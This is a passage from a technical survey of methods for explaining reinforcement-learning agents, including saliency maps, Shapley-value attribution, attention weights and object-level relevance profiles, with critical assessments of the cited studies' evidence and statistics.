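Puri and colleagues show example frames from the Atari games Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders with tighter highlights than the blur method gives. Their measured results come from chess, where they gave 40 fairly strong players 15 puzzles. Players solved 56.67% of the puzzles with no map, 72.41% with SARFA maps, 40.84% with maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.60% with maps from the method of Iyer and colleagues. Puri and colleagues describe the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, but by their own figures, players given these maps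 solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took longer over them.

In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing a random unimportant piece did not change this figure.

Maps score better on both tests if they point to the puzzle's solution. Such maps are useful to a chess player, but a map could point to the solution without reflecting how the program found it. If a weak agent plays the right move for a bad reason, experts should disagree with an accurate map of its reasoning.

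Puri and colleagues note that their approach cannot show the importance of an empty square, because it only removes things. They add that it scores each feature separately, so it can miss features that matter together, such as redundant cues.

### Sharing credit between features

Shapley values account for combinations of features by considering every possible set. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. The method reveals features one at a time, computes the output using only those revealed so far, and credits each feature with the change it causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

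Suppose an agent moves up with probability 0.3 when nothing is known, 0.5 when only the ball is known, 0.3 when only the paddle is known, and 0.9 when both are known.

| Order | Credit to the ball | Credit to the paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Ball first, then paddle | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Paddle first, then ball | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between the output with both features known and the output with neither known. Removing one feature at a time while keeping the other would give 0.6 for the ball and 0.4 for the paddle, which adds up to 1.0 because it counts their joint effect twice. When cues are redundant, this method understates their effect. If either cue alone raises the output from 0 to 1, single removals give both cues zero, while their Shapley values are 0.5 each.

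For n features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over all sets C that leave out feature i, and |C| is the number of features in C. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions together. The credits add up to the total, they combine linearly when two games do, features that always contribute equally get equal credit, and features that never contribute get none. The proof applies to any v. It does not settle which v to use, and for an agent that choice largely decides what the credits mean.

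### Behaviour, prediction and outcome

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, worked out what v could be for an agent and called the framework SVERL. They extended it in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which distinguishes three targets.

- For behaviour, v(C) is the average probability of an action over all the states the agent visits that share the known features.
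- For prediction, v(C) is the average value estimate over the same states.
- For outcome, v(C) is the return the agent would actually collect if, in the state under study, it had to act on the known features alone. It chooses its action there with the averaged probabilities and plays normally everywhere else.

In the ball and paddle example, the 0.5 would then mean that the agent moves up half the time in the states it visits where the ball is at this position.

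Prediction and outcome are easy to confuse because both concern future reward. A four-square grid in the 2023 paper shows the difference. The agent starts in the lower row, where it can expect a return of 8, and moving north takes it to the upper row, where it can expect 9. North is the best move everywhere. When neither row nor column is known, the average prediction is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, whether or not the column is already known, so the row gets a credit of −0.5 for the prediction. The row gets zero credit for the outcome, because the agent goes north whether or not it knows its row.

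In tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, a square can affect the outcome without affecting the agent's value estimate. An agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so its value estimate is 0 in every position and no square gets credit for the prediction. But if the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent can't see them, it may fail to block and lose, so those squares get credit for the outcome.

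An input can also affect what an agent does without affecting its return. The 2025 paper describes a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, left and right lead to the goal by equally long routes, so the sign influences the turn but not the return. At the second junction, the correct turn earns 9 and a wrong one takes the car off the map, so choosing at random earns 4 on average. If either the arrow or the distance on the sign is enough to identify the correct turn, each gets a credit of 2.5, half the difference between 9 and 4.

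A Shapley value for an agent therefore means little until someone specifies the target. Of the three targets, outcome comes closest to measuring which features the agent needs to play well. But it is limited because it hides the features in only one state. If the agent can recover from a single bad move, even features it needs over a whole game will receive small credits.

### Training networks to estimate the credits

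Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a separate average over states for each subset of features, and the number of subsets grows from 256 for eight features to almost 69 billion for 36. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced FastSVERL, which trains networks to estimate these quantities for every state at once.

FastSVERL uses two networks to explain behaviour. The first estimates v(C). In training, the program picks a visited state and a random set of features, C, replaces the other features with a value that never occurs, and trains the network to predict the agent's action probability in the complete state. Many states look the same once some of their features are hidden, so the squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average action probability across those states, which is v(C).

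The second network outputs one credit per feature. The program trains it on random sets C so that the credits of the features in each set add up to as close as possible to v(C) − v(nothing known). The program then divides the difference between the required total and the sum of all the credits equally among the features. In the ball and paddle example, training pushes the ball's credit towards 0.2 and the paddle's towards 0. The total should be 0.6, so the program adds half of the remaining 0.4 to each, which gives the correct values of 0.4 and 0.2. For outcomes, another network estimates the return of an agent that acts on partial information in one state.

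Beechey and Şimşek checked their estimates against exact values in Mastermind-222, a version of the code-breaking game small enough, with 8 features and 53 states, for those values to be calculated. For a DQN agent, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour averages, the outcome averages and the outcome credits. Errors accumulated when one network learned from another's estimates instead of exact values. Training on the agent's stored past experience, even with a correction for the change of policy, gave less accurate estimates than training on its current play.

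An error of 0.01 is less impressive than it may seem, because its square root is 0.1. On a scale of probabilities, a typical error of 0.1 would be half the paddle's credit in the example above. But 0.01 is only an upper limit, so the actual errors may be considerably smaller.

Exact values could not feasibly be computed for three larger versions of the game, which had 24 to 36 features and up to at least 280 billion states. The training loss settled at a low level, but Beechey and Şimşek point out that this does not measure accuracy. The second network can closely reproduce the first one's estimates even when those estimates are wrong. Beechey and Şimşek also show one hand-checked position from the largest game, where three recent guesses narrow down the code. As one would hope, those guesses get most of the credit and empty slots get none.

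### Shapley values for image-based agents

An Atari agent receives 28,224 brightness values, far more inputs than 36 board slots. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) avoid analyzing that many inputs by explaining the agent in terms of 16 features that a convolutional network computes from the screen. They recorded 1,000 episodes per environment and used SHAP, a common estimation method, to compute Shapley values for each of the 16 features in Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. They then trained simple models, including decision trees, to choose the same actions as the agent from the same features.

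In Ms. Pac-Man, the decision trees matched the returns of the DQN and PPO agents almost exactly. In RoadRunner, they achieved 98.9% of the DQN agent's return and 102.7% of the PPO agent's. Qian and colleagues trained the trees on all the recorded states and actions and used the Shapley values only for description, so these results do not validate the Shapley values. The A2C agents provide the clearest check on the values. They took the same action in every state in both games, and their Shapley values were negligible, as they should be when nothing in the input affects the choice.

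A larger problem is that the 16 features have no known meaning. One branch of the Ms. Pac-Man tree tests whether feature 13 is above 0.81, but nobody knows whether that feature relates to a ghost, a pellet or a corridor. Finding out what the agent attends to on the screen would still require another method to trace feature 13 back to the pixels. Qian and colleagues list this loss of meaning as a limitation. Their results are much easier to interpret for LunarLander, a simulated landing task whose eight inputs are physical quantities. Vertical speed was the most influential input for all three agents, which makes sense because the task depends on a soft landing.

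Qian and colleagues also ran a study in which 50 people used a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man to work out the action in four cases, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They chart the answers, response times and ratings, and conclude that the method preserves human comprehension and trust. The task does not support a conclusion this strong, because anyone who can compare two numbers can follow a path down a tree without knowing what the numbers stand for, and a trust rating does not show that the trust is deserved. The materials are also inconsistent. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the worked example for the tree tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08, so it is unclear how the questions relate to that tree.

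### Pictures the agent would never meet

Altering a frame can create an image that never occurs in the game, such as a Pong court with a smeared ball or no paddle. If the output then changes a lot, the agent may rely on the altered object, or its network may be responding erratically to an unfamiliar image. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They did not remove kings from the chessboard, because the resulting positions are illegal, but their method would remove a Pong paddle unless someone prevented it.

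Some alterations are stranger than others. Painting over a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man produces a familiar kind of frame, because pellets vanish when eaten, but painting over a ghost is less natural. Removing the ball in Pong creates a different problem, because the ball is also briefly absent between points. An agent may treat the altered frame as a pause in play, and its response would then show what it does during a pause rather than how it plays without knowing where the ball is.

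The experiment with hint pixels shows that a region does not light up merely because blurring it looks unnatural. The control agents had random pixels in the same place, and blurring those was just as unnatural, but the two groups' maps still differed clearly. A bright region is therefore good evidence that the network uses that region. Its degree of brightness is harder to interpret, because a network that uses a region can respond too strongly to unnatural contents there.

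SVERL hides a feature by averaging the agent's responses over states the agent visits, so the agent never processes an impossible picture. FastSVERL passes its placeholder values only to the helper network, which is trained to interpret them. Beechey and colleagues contrast this approach with earlier studies that applied the SHAP software package directly to agents. The package fills in hidden features as if they were independent of the visible ones, so it can combine a ball from one state with a paddle from another.

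When a method uses only real states, a feature can get credit even if the agent never uses it. Suppose that in a simplified Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are either both high or both low, equally often. One agent moves up when the ball is high and ignores the paddle, while another follows the paddle and ignores the ball.

| Agent, with ball and paddle both high | Averaging over visited states | Treating features as independent |
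|---|---|---|
| Reads only the ball | ball 0.25, paddle 0.25 | ball 0.5, paddle 0 |
| Reads only the paddle | ball 0.25, paddle 0.25 | ball 0, paddle 0.5 |

Averaging over visited states gives the two agents the same credits, because in those states either object's position reveals the agent's move. Real Pong is close to this situation, so the method would not have shown that agents in Delfosse and colleagues' work depended on their opponent.

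Beechey and colleagues accept and defend this consequence. In their road-sign example, the arrow and the distance receive equal credit because either is enough to identify the car's turn. They argue that a network's response to an undefined state has no clear interpretation, and that large networks use every available feature to some degree, so a feature with no role is rare. They also say that their framework works with either kind of averaging, provided users understand the assumption. Their defence is reasonable if the aim is to describe which information is associated with the agent's choices, but it fails if the aim is to find out which of two correlated objects the network uses, as it was in Pong.

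Averaging also requires knowing how often the agent visits each state. This is difficult for images because almost every frame is unique. A few visible pixels may match only one stored frame. The average then equals the agent's response to that frame, and those pixels get full credit regardless of what they show. Beechey and Şimşek note that stored experience covers a large state space only sparsely, and suggest training a model of the state distribution to fill the gaps.

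Better estimates would not distinguish the two Pong agents, however. Researchers would need pictures in which the ball and the paddle are in different places, which ordinary play hardly ever produces. They can create such pictures by changing the game itself and letting the agent play on. This approach fits the view in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) that saliency maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

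## Evidence from attention weights built into the agent

If an agent's network has a layer that computes attention weights, researchers can record them while the agent plays, without altering the picture or running a backward pass. How much they can learn from the weights depends on how that layer works.

### Queries, keys and averages

In the commonest design, the network computes two vectors for every region i of the input: a key kᵢ, which it uses for matching, and a value vᵢ, which holds the information to pass on. It also computes a query q. The inner product q·kᵢ measures how well a region matches the query, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one:

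Aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the key vectors. Some designs leave out the division by √d. The layer then passes on the weighted sum a = Σᵢ Aᵢvᵢ.

If three regions have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after scaling, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each weight is a share of a fixed total, so it also depends on the other regions' scores. If a fourth region appears with a score of 4, the first region's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.11, although its match with the query is unchanged. The weights add up to one even when nothing in the picture is useful, so a bright spot may mark a region that isn't useful to the agent.

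Most networks use several queries at once, often in parallel units called heads, and researchers often average the attention weights over them to get one map. Averaging can hide large differences between them. If one head out of four puts 90% of its weight on the ball and the others put none on it, the average is 22.5%, the same as if all four had put 22.5% on it. The average also counts every head and query equally, although later layers may depend almost entirely on one of them.

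### Early attention agents

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose policy received the picture only through attention. Convolutional layers and a layer with memory turned each frame into keys and values. A second memory layer, which also chose the action, produced four queries from its state at the previous step and received four weighted sums of the values. Because a sum discards position, the designers attached a fixed code for each location to the keys and values.

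The location code also lets researchers tell whether a region got its weight for what was there or for where it was, because each match score is the sum of a content part and a location part. In Enduro, one head scanned the horizon and then tracked approaching cars mainly by content, while another placed its weight mainly by location.

Mott and colleagues call some of these location-based patterns "trip-wires". In Space Invaders, two spots of attention moved with the ship, one on each side, and when a bullet crossed one, the agent dodged the other way. Attention weights can therefore show that an agent attends to a place that is still empty, which blurring and object removal cannot do. But the researchers inferred the trip-wires from watching the agent play, and an agent that reacted to any nearby bullet would look much the same.

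The researchers tested one pattern by pasting an extra fish into frames of the underwater shooting game Seaquest, at a time and place where none appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish existed only in the picture, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent responds to fish rather than to a memorized schedule of when and where they appear, though it comes from a single illustrated sequence.

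The design did not lower the agent's scores. Its median score over 57 Atari games was 407% of a human's, compared with 284.5% for a deeper network without attention. Mott and colleagues also trained versions whose queries did not depend on the agent's state. These did much worse in six of seven games but better in the seventh, Seaquest. The agent clearly played better because of where its queries directed the attention weight, but that doesn't establish why it chose any particular action.

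Mott and colleagues report that unattended regions had weights very close to zero, so little information from them entered the sum. This limits the information the policy can use from those regions but may not eliminate it, because the layers before the attention step had already mixed each position with its neighbours and with earlier frames. The features inside the bright region may therefore contain information about a ball outside it.

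Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) made a smaller change in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*. They inserted an attention module between the convolutional and fully connected layers of the usual Atari network, which made the network about 9% larger. They trained it with PPO on six games, using five random seeds for each. They computed the attention weights with the function log(1 + eˣ) and did not divide them by their total, so all regions can have high weights at once, or none. When they added the division, average scores fell in five of the six games, including a drop from 5,421 to 3,409 in Ms. Pac-Man.

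Compared with the original network, the module gave higher average scores in five games and a slightly lower one in BeamRider. Scores varied widely, especially in Space Invaders, where the average was 9,359 and the standard deviation was 13,230. The results support the modest claim that the module does not harm performance. Nikulin and colleagues also compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked, and the two matched significantly better than chance. This makes the maps plausible to people, but an agent could rely on things that people don't look at.

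### Getting from weights back to pixels

Attention layers usually work on a coarse grid, as Grad-CAM does, so researchers have to project the weights back onto the screen. The simplest way is to enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, but Pham and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* that this puts highlights in the wrong place.

The error can be large in the usual Atari network. Each cell of its final 7-by-7 grid draws on a patch 36 pixels square, and neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart. Enlarging the grid to 84 pixels spaces the cells 12 pixels apart instead, so the middle cell lands correctly but a cell at the edge lands 12 pixels too far out. Nikulin and colleagues avoided this error by drawing the whole patch behind each cell, but this made the maps blurry. They also built a network with smaller patches, which gave sharper maps but lower scores.

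Pham and Cangelosi made the projection exact by using windows that don't overlap in the network's first convolutional layers, so each pixel belongs to exactly one patch. Two small layers give every patch a score, a softmax over all patches turns the scores into a single mask of weights, and the network multiplies each patch's features by its weight. Ordinary overlapping convolutions follow, because the network learned less well without them. On the two reported summary scores for 57 Atari games, this design reached 944% and 157% of human performance, compared with 955% and 146% for the same attention with overlapping windows throughout.

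With a single mask, researchers do not have to average over heads, and one map is easier to read than four. But the mask does not separate the stacked frames, so a moving ball leaves a trail in it, and nobody can tell which of the ball's positions the agent relied on.

Pham and Cangelosi judged interpretability by eye. They conclude that their masks are clear in all 57 games, and that the maps of Mott and colleagues are often displaced or hard to understand, even in games where that agent scores reasonably well. They attribute this to the overlapping windows. That may explain the displacement, but a map could also be hard to understand because it accurately shows a puzzling strategy. When Pham and Cangelosi ran an agent trained on one game in another, the mask still picked out objects, which they take as evidence that it is reliable in unfamiliar settings. But the agent had never learned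 what those objects were for, so the mask may partly follow whatever stands out visually.

### Do the weights explain the output?

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a network's output began in language processing. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues summarize both sides in *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026). In "Attention is not explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based importance scores. In "Attention is not not explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the weights can be informative if researchers validate them properly.

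The formula for the weighted sum shows how weights and gradients can come apart. If some part x of the input changes slightly, the sum a changes at the rate

∂a/∂x = Σᵢ Aᵢ (∂vᵢ/∂x) + Σᵢ vᵢ (∂Aᵢ/∂x).

The first term is the effect of x on the content that the layer passes on, and the second is its effect on how the layer distributes attention weight. An attention map shows only the weights Aᵢ, not how strongly the values respond to the input or how easily the weights would change. A disagreement between the map and gradients therefore doesn't show that either measurement is faulty, but it does mean that a region's weight can't be treated as the size of its effect on the output.

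Agents show the same mismatch. In the master's thesis *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2021) trained several attention agents on Atari games and compared their attention maps with perturbation maps made by the blurring method. For an Enduro agent built to the design of Mott and colleagues, the attention maps stayed mostly static while the perturbation maps followed oncoming cars and the curve of the road. This is possible under the formula because the output changes whenever the values at the weighted positions change, even if every Aᵢ stays constant.

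George trained that agent for tens of millions of steps, whereas Mott and colleagues used two billion in their comparison of query types, so longer training might have produced maps that changed more. But a variant with a different kind of memory played all four test games well and also had largely static maps. In Pong, three of its four heads hardly changed and the fourth shifted towards the ball, so averaging the heads would have diluted the only informative pattern.

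George made the comparison by eye, and the maps exaggerate some patterns. He rescaled each head's weights between their own lowest and highest values, so a head that spread its attention almost evenly could look as vivid as one that concentrated it on the ball.

### A network whose computation is known

Attention weights are easier to judge when the right answer is known independently. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, nearly meet this condition with a very small language model that has one attention layer with one head. The task is to find a path through a network of 100 nodes joined by one-way links. The model receives a start node and a target node and writes out a path one node at a time.

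The researchers first trained the network to imitate sample paths, then continued with two reinforcement-learning methods, policy gradient and Q-learning. Policy gradient raises the probability of paths that earned a reward. Q-learning, which DQN also uses, estimates the value of each next step. At several points in training, the researchers averaged the attention weights over the same set of sample paths, so any change in the average must come from changes in the network, not from new inputs.

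During imitation, attention to the target node rose quickly and then declined somewhat, though it remained dominant. During reinforcement learning it kept rising under both methods, and under Q-learning it ended above 95%. Even so, the trained model can't be choosing its next step almost entirely by looking at the target, because a valid step also has to follow a link from the current node.

The information about the current node takes another route. Like most language models, this one has a residual connection, which carries each position's own content past the attention layer and adds it back afterwards. Attention weights do not record it. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which attention rests entirely on the target. They prove that Q-learning with rewards for individual steps settles on the following score for moving to node k:

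score(k) = L + R − 1,

where L is 1 if a link leads from the current node to k, and R is 1 if the target is reachable from k. A useful step scores 1, a step that meets only one condition scores 0, and a step that meets neither scores −1. The current node and the target thus matter equally, although the attention weights are 0% and 100%.

The proof assumes this attention pattern instead of deriving it, so it does not explain why the real model's attention to the target rose. It is still a clear counterexample to treating attention weights as a measure of importance, and many modern networks have residual connections. In an agent with these connections, a low weight on an object means only that little information about it passed through that layer to that position.

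### Three driving agents with different rewards

Benabdelouahad and colleagues asked whether the reward used in training changes where an agent's attention goes, leaving aside whether attention explains decisions. They compared three simulated drivers that had the same architecture and learning algorithm but different rewards. All three were trained on recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

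- The basic reward subtracts 1 for a collision, for leaving the road and for running a red light.
- The minimal reward also adds 0.2 for progress along the planned route and subtracts 0.2 for leaving it.
- The complete reward further adds 0.2 for comfortable driving and subtracts 0.1 for speeding. It also includes a penalty that grows from 0 to 0.2 as the estimated time to a collision falls from 1.5 seconds to zero.

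At every step the network receives 280 tokens, each a short vector describing one item, such as a point on the road or a nearby vehicle at one moment. Its encoder, a Perceiver, compresses these tokens using 16 learned queries. The researchers took the softmax attention weights from the first layer that does this, averaged them over heads and queries, and summed them by token category. The attention profile is the average of these sums over a set of states.

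They ran the complete and minimal agents on 50 scenarios of up to eight seconds each, with ten decisions per second. The basic agent drove in only three scenarios. The last column of the table shows each category's attention under the complete reward divided by its share of the tokens, so 1 means the category got as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly across tokens.

| Input | Tokens | Basic | Minimal | Complete | Complete, relative to even spread |
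|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | 10 | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% | 4.6 |
| Road geometry | 200 | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% | 0.73 |
| Other road users | 40 | not reported | 4.2% | 5.6% | 0.39 |
| Own vehicle and traffic lights (by subtraction) | 30 | not reported | 19.6% | 25.9% | 2.4 |

The raw attention figures are misleading unless they are corrected for the number of tokens. Road geometry gets about half of the attention under the complete reward, but it makes up 71% of the tokens, so each road point gets less than an even share. The correction also changes the interpretation of the basic agent. Benabdelouahad and colleagues describe its route attention of 7.1% as nearly irrelevant, but the route makes up only ten of the 280 tokens and would get 3.6% if attention were spread evenly, so each route token received about twice the average.

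Dividing by token count can also mislead, because it treats all tokens in a category as equally useful. The 40 slots are for eight nearby road users at five moments, and on a quiet street some slots may be empty. The figure of 0.39 could then understate the attention to the road users who are present.

The rise in route attention from 7.1% to 33.5% fits the idea that an agent rewarded for following a route learns to use it. The later fall to 16.4% fits this idea less well. According to the study, route attention tracks the navigation reward, but the minimal and complete agents have identical navigation terms. Perhaps route attention depends on how large those terms are relative to the others. Three other terms changed along with the collision penalty, so the study cannot attribute the fall to that penalty alone. Of the 17.1 percentage points that the route lost, 9.4 went to road geometry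 and only 1.4 to other road users.

### Risk and attention within a drive

The researchers also asked whether attention to other road users rises with risk. They scored risk from 0, for a collision at least three seconds away, to 1, for an imminent one. Across all 3,676 steps of the complete agent's drives, the Spearman correlation between risk and attention, which compares their rankings, was only 0.088.

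Pooling steps from different drives can hide a relationship that exists in every one of them. Suppose that on a motorway, risk goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 while attention to other road users goes from 8% to 9% to 10%. In a city, risk goes from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 while attention goes from 3% to 4% to 5%. The rank correlation is 1 within each drive but −0.54 across all six steps, because the riskier drive has less attention to other road users overall.

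Benabdelouahad and colleagues therefore calculated a correlation ρ for each drive and averaged the results with the Fisher transform. They converted each correlation to z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)], averaged the z values and converted the average back. The transform stretches the scale near 1 and −1, where correlations bunch together, which makes the sampling error more even. For correlations of 0 and 0.9, this method gives an average of 0.63, while the ordinary mean is 0.45.

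The correlation was 0.291, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.125 to 0.442. Consecutive steps are only a tenth of a second apart and far from independent, which casts doubt on the finding that 80.6% of the individual correlations were significant. The confidence interval is more reliable, because it evidently reflects differences between drives. An interval based only on the number of steps would be narrower, from about 0.25 to 0.33.

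The researchers present 0.088 as a 3.3-fold underestimate caused by pooling, but the two figures they compare cover different scenarios. The pooled figure includes all 50, while the average of 0.291 includes only the 31 in which risk varied substantially. Excluding scenarios with nearly constant risk is reasonable because they provide little evidence of how attention responds to risk, but isolating the effect of pooling would require pooling the same 31 scenarios. The advice to analyse scenarios separately is still sound.

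Danger may also coincide with heavier traffic, which could draw more attention simply by filling more slots. When the researchers controlled for the number of road users, a correlation of 0.262 fell only to 0.247.

### How much the reward explains

Several of the study's more striking numbers come from scenarios chosen because they show the effect. In the 16 scenarios where the correlation already exceeded 0.3, the complete agent's average attention to other road users reportedly rose by 77% under threat, from 3.9% to 6.8%. The minimal agent's attention rose by 89% in the same scenarios, from 2.5% to 4.6%, so the response to danger does not depend on the collision penalty.

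The claim that the penalty teaches the complete agent a "vigilance prior", a habit of watching other road users even when there is no threat, has a similar problem. In 16 of 26 suitable scenarios, the complete agent did give them more attention than the minimal agent during calm phases, by an average of 151%. That average excludes the other ten scenarios, where the gap was absent or reversed. If the reward made no difference and each scenario were a coin toss, 16 or more out of 26 would still occur about 16% of the time. One scenario also raises the average with a gap of 564%, chiefly because the minimal agent's attention was just 0.6%. Without that scenario, the average would be about 123%.

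The agents also did not see the same things, because each drove for itself and their situations diverged after the start of a scenario, as Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge. One agent's calm phase might be in an empty lane and the other's in a queue of cars. The first step of a scenario allows a cleaner comparison because both agents start from the same recorded second of traffic, and the researchers say the gap is already there. Averaging over the first step of all 50 scenarios would test the claim much better than the selected calm phases do.

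In five scenarios, attention rose with risk in the complete agent and fell in the minimal one. In one of these, the correlation between attention and risk was 0.61 for the complete agent and −0.39 for the minimal one. The study attributes these reversals to the reward because the agents shared everything else, including the random seed that set their initial weights. But a shared seed does not keep two training runs comparable. Once the rewards lead to different updates, the agents act differently and collect different data, and small early differences can grow. Two runs with the same reward and different seeds might also differ in their attention.

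Separating the effect of the reward from this ordinary variation requires several runs per reward. The study reports driving accuracy over three seeds: 96.73% for basic, 97.26% for minimal and 97.44% for complete, with standard deviations between 0.34 and 0.70 points. Accuracy therefore varies about as much between seeds as between rewards. The attention analysis covers only one agent per reward, so it is unknown whether the same is true of attention. The agents also came from two teams. The developers of the training framework supplied the basic and minimal ones, and Benabdelouahad and colleagues trained the complete one with the same setup.

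The twofold difference in route attention between the complete and minimal agents is the most convincing one, because it is large and based on all 50 scenarios. But it comes from two trained networks, and researchers would need to train agents with more seeds to show that the reward caused it.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest that developers could use such profiles to check whether a reward has the intended effect, but developers would also need to examine the driving. In one scenario, all three agents paid more attention to other road users as risk rose, with correlations of 0.77 for the complete and minimal agents and 0.99 for the basic agent. The basic agent had the highest correlation but was the only one that failed to complete the drive.

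## Object-level attention and its course through training

The driving study added up attention weights over categories of input, such as route points and vehicles, and compared the totals between agents. Researchers can do the same with saliency maps. They add up the saliency of each object's pixels, such as those of a ball, and average each object's total over many states to get an attention profile. Repeating the measurement at each checkpoint gives an attention trajectory, which can show when in training an agent begins to rely on an object.

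### From a heatmap to a profile

Beylier and colleagues compute their main profiles with LRP. They need a set of states, usually 50, and a label for each pixel that belongs to an object. For Atari games, they read the positions of moving objects from the game's memory and give static objects fixed areas. For each state x, they then run the two LRP passes described earlier and combine the results:

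1. Run the first pass to give each unit k in the last hidden layer, which has 512 units in the Atari agents, a relevance Rₖ. Keep the smallest set S of units that together hold at least 90% of the total.
2. Run the second pass from each unit in S separately, starting with a relevance of 1, to get one map of the pixels per unit.
3. In each unit's map, add up the relevance of the pixels that belong to an object o. Call this sum Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾.
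4. Multiply each sum by the unit's own relevance Rₖ and add up the results over S.

Averaging over all N states gives the object's place in the profile:

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x), with k running over the units in S.

Suppose two units hold 50% and 42% of the relevance in one state of Pong, so the other 510 can be ignored. The first unit's map gives the ball 0.6 and the agent's paddle 0.1, and the second unit's map gives the ball 0.1 and the paddle 0.5. The ball then scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.342, and the paddle scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.26. If these are the only labelled objects, the ball's share is 57% and the paddle's is 43%.

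Dropping the weaker units saves time and removes some noise. Beylier and colleagues tested how much the settings matter by sampling 3,072 combinations of relevance threshold (10% to 100%) and number of images (5 to 200). The number of images affected the values, but the overall pattern was similar even with few images.

The published curves show proportions that normally exclude the background, so a share of 60% means 60% of the attention on labelled objects. Excluding the background leaves out relatively little of the total in LRP maps, but more than half of it in gradient maps.

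As the formulas are written, the first LRP pass also starts from all of the network's outputs at once, not just the output for the action the agent chose. These outputs are value estimates for DQN, but apparently action scores for A2C and PPO. Wang and colleagues' maps of Enduro showed that value estimates and action preferences can depend on different parts of the screen, so part of any difference between the algorithms' profiles could come from the type of output used.

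### Sums, averages and combinations

The 2024 version of the measure by Beylier and colleagues used 150 frames and divided each object's summed relevance by the number of its pixels with nonzero relevance. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, which tracked objects in Breakout five years earlier, used a third measure, the average relevance of an object's pixels divided by the average relevance of all pixels in the frame.

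The choice matters most when objects differ greatly in size. In an 84-by-84 picture of Breakout, the full wall of bricks covers roughly a thousand pixels and the ball covers one or two. Suppose a map with a total relevance of 1 assigns 0.1 to each of the ball's two pixels, 0.001 to each of 300 wall pixels, nothing to the other 700 wall pixels, and the rest to the background.

| Measure | Ball | Wall |
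|---|---|---|
| Sum over the object's pixels | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average over its nonzero pixels | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Average over all its pixels, relative to the frame's average | 706 | 2.1 |

The agent attends more to the wall than to the ball if attention is measured by the sum, but far more to the ball if it is measured by either average. The sum measures how much of the output LRP traces to an object, while the averages measure how intensely the map marks it. When the average covers only nonzero pixels, a wall with a single marked pixel can score as high as a ball marked all over.

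Comparing different objects within one profile is therefore risky. Comparing the same object between two agents is safer if both agents are measured on the same pictures, because the object is then the same size for both. Beylier and colleagues rely mostly on this kind of comparison.

The 2024 version also counted combinations of objects. For each unit, it set a threshold at 25% of the highest average relevance of any object. A unit counted as attending to the ball and the paddle together if both exceeded the threshold and every other object scored zero. Read literally, this rule would match no combination for a unit with slight relevance on a third object, so the program presumably sets scores below the threshold to zero first. The results depend on the threshold, because a value near zero would group almost all objects together and a value near 100% would leave only the top object.

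In trained Pong agents, the units mostly responded to the ball alone, to the ball with the agent's paddle, or to the ball with the opponent's paddle. This unit-level result is useful because an agent has to relate its paddle to the ball, and a profile with 50% on each object could come from units that respond to both or from separate groups that each respond to one. Even a combined response doesn't show that a unit computes the distance between the two objects, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that object labels can obscure relations such as distance and speed.

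### Size, speed and boundaries

To find out how much an object's appearance affects the attention profile, Beylier and colleagues trained three A2C agents on each of several versions of Pong with larger, smaller, faster or slower objects. When they doubled the ball's scale and left the paddles unchanged, the ball received substantially more attention even before training. An untrained network has no strategy, so the extra attention must come from the image and the method used to measure attention.

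In the version with a large ball, attention to the paddles fell during training, whereas it rose slightly in the ordinary version. The agents also learned sooner, after about 2 million steps instead of 3 million. When all the objects were smaller, learning took about 5 million steps. Beylier and colleagues suggest that agents with a large ball rely more on tracking it. That is plausible, but size affects both the measurement and the difficulty of the game, and they say their experiment can't fully separate the two. Reporting each attention profile as a change from the untrained network would remove some of the measurement bias, though not if the bias changes as the network learns.

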